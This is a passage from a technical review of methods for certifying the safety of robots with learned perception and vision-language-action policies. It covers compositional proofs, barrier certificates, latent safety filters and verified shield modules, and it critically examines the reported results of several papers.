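For bright light, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6 percent after ten scenarios and 63 percent after 100. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 0.306, and the limit reaches 84 percent after five scenarios.

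Their second system, a simulated race car with a laser rangefinder, shows why the condition on the starting states is necessary. Four left turns in a row failed with a probability of at most 33.8 percent, while a right turn and two straights followed by one left turn failed with a probability of up to 51.4 percent. When the second sequence ended with a right turn instead, it failed in at most 6.0 percent of cases. The last left turn must therefore have added at least 45 percentage points, more than all four left turns combined in the first sequence, because the car entered it from less favourable states. A new planner could have the same effect on an unchanged component.

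Engineers can reuse most of the calculation. Analysing TaxiNet's two scenarios took 80 seconds, and analysing any sequence of them after that took almost no time. Analysing 64 bright scenarios as one large model took 482 seconds. To add fog, engineers would need images and an analysis for fog only, then a check that its starting condition fits the other scenarios.

Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the failure probabilities are rough because their models are highly simplified. The analysis uses the observed error frequencies as if they were exact, without the confidence intervals that Peper and colleagues included. It also draws a new perception error at every step, based only on the aircraft's current cell and the lighting. If a real network repeats the same mistake while the view barely changes, the aircraft may drift further than the model predicts.

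### Joining barrier certificates across layers

The same question applies to control layers. A safety filter for a walking robot may treat the robot as a point that moves at whatever velocity the filter commands, while a lower layer moves the legs to follow that velocity. The filter's proof may not hold for the real robot, which lags behind the point.

Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, give conditions under which the proof still holds. Let b be the filter's safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and let V measure how badly the robot follows the commanded velocity. V is never negative. The layers must satisfy

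- dV/dt ≤ −λV
- db/dt ≥ −αb − γV

where α, λ and γ are positive constants. The first inequality means that the lower layer corrects its error at a rate of at least λ. The second limits how fast the margin can shrink, with an allowance for the tracking error. The combined certificate is

H = (λ − α)b − γV

If λ is greater than α, substituting the two inequalities gives dH/dt ≥ −αH. So if H starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, and since V is never negative, b can't become negative either.

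For example, let α = 1 and γ = 2. If λ = 3, the robot is safe if V starts no larger than b. If λ = 1.5, V must start no larger than a quarter of b. If λ is below 1, the lower layer corrects its errors more slowly than the filter lets the margin shrink, so this certificate gives no guarantee, even if the filter and the lower layer each work as designed.

Ames and colleagues had already derived this result from a general theorem about combining barrier certificates, which also requires that, at every state, at least one command satisfies all the certificates. They point out that having a separate safe command for each certificate is not enough. For instance, an obstacle certificate might require a balancing robot to slow down at 1 m/s² or more while its balance certificate allows at most 0.8 m/s², so no command satisfies both.

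The paper contains no experiments. The filter receives the robot's true state, so the theorem does not cover perception error. The researchers expect the theorem to extend to three or more layers but have not proved this.

### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines different kinds of evidence about a robot's parts. Engineers describe each component's inputs and outputs, give it contracts, and support each contract with a proof, a set of simulated tests or an explicit assumption. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the proofs. The tests give a Clopper-Pearson bound on how often the contract holds.

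The tool then combines the contracts with five operators. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the proved minimum probabilities of two contracts.

| Operator | Use | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Derive a weaker contract from a stronger one | p₁ |
| Composition | Join contracts for different components | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Conjunction | Keep both contracts for one component | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
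| Strong merge | Promise both guarantees where both assumptions hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 |
| Weak merge | Join contracts that cover different conditions | q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂ |

In the last row, q is the share of runs in which the first contract's assumption holds. The formula p₁ + p₂ − 1 is the union bound, so it holds even when two components fail for the same reason. The confidence levels multiply if the engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently, so two results with 99.9 percent confidence give 99.8 percent together.

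One case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the car ahead. It uses the middle of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. They proved in Lean that when both conditions hold, the middle reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance, however wrong the camera is. The proof covered 35 percent of the simulated scenes, so they spent all their testing time on the other 65 percent.

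The other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor. Proofs and assumptions covered 53 percent of its scenes. The table shows the minimum probability of meeting the safety contract after eight hours of simulation.

| System | With ScenicProver | Baseline | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 94.59% | 91.55% | 99.8% |
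| Drone | 99.81% | 99.61% | 99.9% |

Vin and colleagues describe both baselines as testing the system as a whole. This is accurate for the drone, but the car baseline tested the complete perception system and combined the result with the same assumption about the brakes, that they work as specified with at least 99 percent probability. The braking result therefore shows the benefit of separating easy conditions from hard ones, not of separating the car into parts.

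The drone's bound improved only because of the assumed guarantees. The drone passed all 1,752 baseline simulations. With ScenicProver, it passed all 1,738 simulations in the difficult conditions, and the tool counted another 1,980 scenes as passes without simulating them. When there are no failures, the bound depends only on the number of passes. If a manufacturer's specification were wrong, those 1,980 passes would no longer count.

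The published counts for the car are hard to reconcile. Across all conditions, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid simulations, or 6.1 percent. In the difficult 65 percent of conditions, it failed in 197 of 3,643, or 5.4 percent. If it never failed in the other 35 percent, as the assumed guarantees imply in the proof, the overall rate should have been about 3.5 percent. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated their guarantees, or the two sets of simulations differed in some other way. If the sensors did violate their guarantees, ScenicProver's lower bound of 95.59 percent on perception's success rate is too high, since perception succeeded in only 93.88 percent of the simulations across all conditions.

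Both studies also avoid the hardest part of the problem. Each simulated sensor reports the true value plus an error. Even the camera, which stands in for a machine-learning system, reports the true distance plus random noise, so no neural network interprets an image. The researchers also assumed that the speedometer is perfect and that the drone follows its commands to within certain limits in moderate wind.

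Vin and colleagues write that engineers need to retest or verify only the components they change. This is true of the Lean proofs, which cover every possible run, but less clear for the tests. The composition rule requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs. A new controller changes that distribution because the car drives differently, so the old perception tests and the new controller tests would come from different distributions.

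The proofs, at least, have become faster to write. The researchers spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, while the AI system Claude Code wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs, so engineers don't have to trust the AI, but Lean doesn't check whether the assumptions about the sensors are realistic.

### The case for testing only the whole robot

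A sceptic can argue that only evidence about the whole robot counts, because contracts cover only the interactions that someone thought to include. For example, a sudden load on the motors might lower the battery voltage, which could slow the computer and weaken the electric brakes at the same time. None of the wall robot's contracts covers voltage, but trials of the complete robot would include the effect whenever it occurred.

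Component scores can also mislead. In the comparison of seven planners, those that closely matched recorded driving did not drive better in simulation. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the complete system behaves correctly. They conclude that engineers should keep the evidence about the parts and connect it.

The main weakness of relying only on whole-robot trials is that they have to start again after every update. They also reveal little about why a robot failed.

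Whole-robot trials are more useful as a check on a composed guarantee. Suppose the contracts imply that the robot fails in at most 1 percent of runs, but it fails in 10 of 300 trials. If the limit were correct, a set of 300 trials would go this badly only about once in a thousand times. The engineers would know that at least one assumption was wrong, though not which one. Tests of the complete perception system exposed the conflicting counts for ScenicProver's car in this way.

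### What remains unsolved for learned components

The combination rules are sound, and engineers can often prove that conventional parts, such as a simple controller, meet their contracts. Nobody can yet prove this of a large vision network for every image a real camera might record. Păsăreanu and colleagues can state exactly what TaxiNet has to get right in their model of the aircraft, but they cannot prove that it does, so they have to monitor it.

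They also treat perception as a single unit. A robot with separate networks for its camera and lidar needs an assumption for each, and they leave the problem of splitting the single assumption to future work. A bad split would either allow margins that are too loose in combination or demand more accuracy than the networks can deliver.

Statistical evidence about a learned part may not hold when another part changes. Engineers would need an error bound for every state the modified robot can reach, which takes far more data than estimating an average error. Or they could prove that the modified robot uses its perception network under the same conditions as before, as the rule for joining scenarios requires. Watson and colleagues can check this for a few discrete lighting conditions, but their method does not yet cover gradual changes such as dusk.

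Over long runs, none of these methods gives a useful limit when a network's errors persist from frame to frame in an unknown way. The union bound still applies but soon becomes too large to help, and Watson and colleagues' sharper calculation depends on a model of how errors occur at each step.

None of these studies has tested composition directly. To do so, engineers would certify a real robot from its parts, retrain its vision network and renew only the evidence for that network. They would then run enough trials of the complete robot to see whether the new guarantee holds.

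## Can guarantees reach policies that act directly from images?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate vision network to certify or retrain, and it outputs no position estimate that a perception contract could bound. Many proofs also need an equation for how the world responds to each command, which engineers have for a braking vehicle but not for a shirt that a robot is folding.

For some tasks, the state is hard to define. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but no short list of positions and speeds shows when the spill becomes unavoidable. CertVLA does not need such a list because it limits only how far a patch can change the robot's actions. It does not prove anything about how those actions affect the bag.

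### Image policies in a known physical system

The missing position estimate is the smaller obstacle to guarantees for these policies. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed controllers that turn a 96 by 96 pixel image directly into a command, in four simulated systems with known equations of motion. As in the TaxiNet studies, they replaced the camera with a network that generates an image for each state. Earlier generators also took random inputs, so the verifier had to allow for a range of them. Geng and colleagues removed these inputs and trained the generator to produce images that make the controller act as it does on real ones. This made the computed range of outcomes 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

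They then divided the starting states into cells. If a cell stayed undecided because the bounds were too loose, their program tested halving it along each state variable by simulating a run from the centre of each half, then chose the cut that changed the controller's actions most. For a pole balancing on a moving cart, 8.18 percent of the starting states were still undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.88 percent when the program halved every variable at once. For a braking car, 55.55 percent remained undecided. The decided states include those that the verifier proved unsafe.

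The proofs cover 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds for the pole and 2 seconds for the car. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs hold only for the generated images. A generator that produces only one image per state can't represent changes in lighting.

### Latent safety filters

When nobody can write down the state, a robot can learn its own description of it. A learned world model contains an encoder, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a second network that predicts the next latent state after any action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such a model to work out which situations the robot can still save. They label images as safe or failed, for instance by whether sweets lie on the table. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from the labels to be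 positive for safe latent states z and negative for failures. The safety value is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, every sequence of actions leads to a predicted failure. This is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a learned model in place of the physics. The filter lets the policy act while the value of the predicted next state stays above a small margin. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over.

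In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the researchers approximated V by reinforcement learning on imagined runs. The filter's safety is therefore unproven. They add that even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

Researchers can measure the approximation's accuracy on problems where the right answer is known. For a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, the image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3 percent of states as safe. In tests from 250 starting states where an exact controller could keep the car safe, the learned safety policy did so in 240. A policy trained the same way on the true state succeeded in 246, so using images explains only some of the failures.

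In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A block fell in 36 percent of runs without the filter and 20 percent with it. With 50 runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In one recorded accident, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

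For a test on a real arm, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs with a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which sweets spilled. They then tested the filter on a policy deliberately taught to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, but the robot still spilled at least one sweet in about a quarter of 15 runs. All but one of these spills involved less than 5 percent of the bag's contents.

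Later work mostly studies how the learned model can be wrong. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically certify the real system, because a filter can use only the information the encoder keeps. If an open bag and a sealed bag have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so it will either allow a spill from the open bag or block a harmless movement of the sealed one.

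Prediction errors can also cause a safety filter to fail. In a simulated pouring task in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the ordinary filter relied on an optimistic prediction and intervened too late. The robust version accounts for harmful disturbances to the predicted latent state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses predictions that fall outside the training data. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) becomes more cautious as observed prediction errors grow. Like other adaptive conformal methods, it may adjust too late to prevent the first failure.

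### A theorem for a learned world model

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) proves a probabilistic limit on the one-step prediction error of a learned world model. It measures these errors on held-out data and uses conformal prediction to set a limit whose size and shape depend on the latent state and the action. To keep the total chance of failure over T steps at δ, it allows δ/T at each step. For example, a 5 percent chance of failure over 20 steps allows 0.25 percent per step, which requires at least 399 calibration cases.

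The planner then uses system level synthesis, as VISION-SLS does, to compute a tube around the planned path. It keeps the tube within the region that the calibration data cover and away from latent states that a learned classifier marks as violations. The theorem states that the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem assumes that errors during the planned run are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The researchers collected calibration data from varied runs to make this plausible, but the planner may still choose unusual states. The theorem also covers only the latent state. Whether the real rope misses the obstacle depends on the classifier, which the researchers calibrated separately on labelled images.

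The table shows how often each method respected the constraint in about 35 simulated runs per task.

| Task and constraint | With tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, limits on one joint angle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94.29% | 30.56% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69.44% | 37.14% |

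The tubes clearly helped in the two harder tasks. The comparison with the latent filter is less informative, because its score of zero may mean that this particular filter had not learned the constraint. Even 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with two real arms, but they ran the planner without tubes or safety constraints, so the guarantee has not yet been tested on hardware.

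### A small module with the last word

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) leave the large model unverified and prove properties of a much smaller network that chooses the final action. The large model processes the images and the instruction, then outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as 11 laser distances. A verifier checks that the small network never drives the robot towards a close obstacle, whatever numbers it receives from the large model. The proof therefore holds even if the large model hallucinates, and engineers could replace the large model without repeating the proof, as long as the small network stays the same.

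The verifier divides the small network's inputs into a certified region and a remainder. It ensures, with 99.99 percent confidence in most of the experiments, that at most a share ρ = 0.005 of the certified region is actually unsafe. A run-time shield checks actions only in the remainder. Let c be the certified share of the inputs, T the number of steps and R the highest possible return (total reward) in an episode. D measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate on some inputs, and equals 1 if it visits all of them equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove three limits:

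- Share of steps with a violation ≤ ρ·D·c
- Share of steps in which the shield may be needed ≤ D·(1 − c)
- Lost return ≤ T·D·(1 − c)·R

These limits are loose. In the indoor task with a custom controller, c is 0.789 and T is 500. Even with D = 1, the first limit allows about two violations per full-length episode. The third allows a loss of 105 times the highest possible return, so it doesn't usefully constrain the loss. The measured results were much better, with no violations in any task with the shield on.

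| Simulated task | Certified inputs | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor driving, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor driving, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor walking robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The VLA's success rate fell the most, by 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only 1.13 percent of its actions. On a real wheeled robot, the researchers recorded no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8 percent without it. A result of no collisions in 18 episodes is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15 percent. The robot's success rate was 61.1 percent both with and without the shield.

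The proof is about sensor readings, so it covers only obstacles that the sensors detect. If the 11 laser rays are evenly spread over 180 degrees, neighbouring rays are 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a table leg can fit between them undetected. Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that can be recognised only by understanding the scene, such as a glass placed too near the edge of a table. A spill from a bag would be another such hazard.

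### Keeping the robot where its demonstrations apply

A policy learned from demonstrations is most reliable in situations similar to the demonstrations. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) tries to find those situations and keep the robot in them. Its safe set contains the arm positions from which the goal is visible and the view resembles the demonstration images. To score this resemblance, the method reconstructs the scene from photographs, generates the view from a new position and passes it through the policy's own vision network. It then measures the distance D between the network's output and its typical output for demonstration images, relative to the normal spread. The score is e^(−D²/2), which falls quickly as D grows.

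To keep the arm inside the safe set, a recovery controller uses a condition that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. A robot can stay in a set if, at every point on the boundary, some command moves it inwards or along the boundary. In terms of a barrier function h, the command must not make h fall on the boundary. The controller looks for the command that meets this condition and is closest to the policy's own.

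For an arm that can move freely in every direction, this shows that the arm can stay in the set. The paper's further claim, that the policy will then reach its goal, assumes that a visible goal and a familiar view are enough. In a sweet-sorting task on a real arm, recovery raised success rates from 50–70 percent to 82–87 percent, but the remaining failures suggest that the assumption does not always hold. The inequality in the printed formula for the recovery controller is also reversed, so at the boundary it would allow only commands that keep h the same or reduce it. This may be a misprint, but anyone checking the certificate would have to correct it first.

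Ahmed and Begum (2026) describe the guarantee in *TAIL-Safe* as empirical rather than formal. They built a digital copy of the scene from 100 photographs and ran the policy in it about 500 times. It failed in roughly 40 percent of the runs. They used these runs to train a network to predict the lowest safety score that would follow each action. The score is based on whether the robot can see, recognise and grasp the object. When the predicted score is negative, the program adjusts the action in small steps until the prediction is positive.

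With objects up to 5 cm and 30 degrees out of place, the policy succeeded in 20 to 25 percent of runs on its own and in all 50 real runs of each of two tasks with the monitor. One of the reported baselines, 25.0 percent of 50 runs, would be 12.5 runs, so the exact improvement is uncertain. The predictions become unreliable for larger displacements. The digital copy also predicted success for 8 percent of the grasps that failed in reality, so the learned safe set is probably too large near the moment of contact.

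### Every verifier has limits

A system that judges a robot's behaviour needs evidence that its own judgements can be trusted. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 of these systems, called verifiers, and compares their availability (how early and often they can give verdicts, and with how few resources) with their credibility (how much one can learn about the task from a good score). It groups the verifiers by whether their judgements come from people, formal rules, a trained network or signals inside the robot's own model, and finds that credibility falls as availability rises across these four families.

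Spilling illustrates the trade-off. A person can reliably see that sweets are on the table, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill. The latent safety filter on the real arm assessed safety 15 times per second, but the survey places such filters in the last family, where a score describes the model and only indirectly the task. Ahmed and Begum found an extreme case. They trained five copies of a policy and used disagreement between them as a warning, but this separated safe from unsafe steps hardly better than guessing because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

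Wan and colleagues note that even a formal verifier's guarantees hold only if the rule, the state estimate and the assumed dynamics represent the task correctly.

The survey describes a pattern among existing methods and does not prove that a credible verifier that needs little computation is impossible. For collisions, the small network of Corsi and colleagues comes close to having one, since most of the checking happens before the robot moves. This works because the checks cover only what a few distance sensors can measure.

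### Certifiable design or capability first

Some engineers would design robots for certification, with simple sensors and a small component that decides which actions are allowed. They can point out that a proof needs a property someone can state and a component a verifier can handle, and that both are much harder to add after training. Such a component can also have little effect on performance; the custom indoor controller's shield lowered its success rate by less than two percentage points. Learned safe sets, by contrast, can fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the policies they guard.

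Supporters of end-to-end policies can object that this approach certifies robots only against hazards that are easy to measure. A household robot that never touches a wall can still pour boiling water over someone's hand. Accepting only tasks with a well-defined state also rules out much of what makes these robots useful, including folding laundry. On this view, capability has to come first, and trials, monitors and learned filters then provide the evidence of safety. Ahmed and Begum openly give up formal guarantees so that their monitor works with existing policies.

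A spill filter that stayed within a failure rate announced in advance would strongly support the end-to-end side. The test would have to use bags, tables and lighting that were randomly sampled from household conditions and had not appeared in training. If the robot completed 300 such runs without a spill, its spill rate in those conditions would be below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The filter would also have to let the robot finish its task.

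The case for certifiable design would be much stronger if a small verified module, perhaps using a tilt sensor and a scale, prevented spills on a real arm and lowered the success rate of the VLA it guarded by only one or two percentage points instead of twelve.
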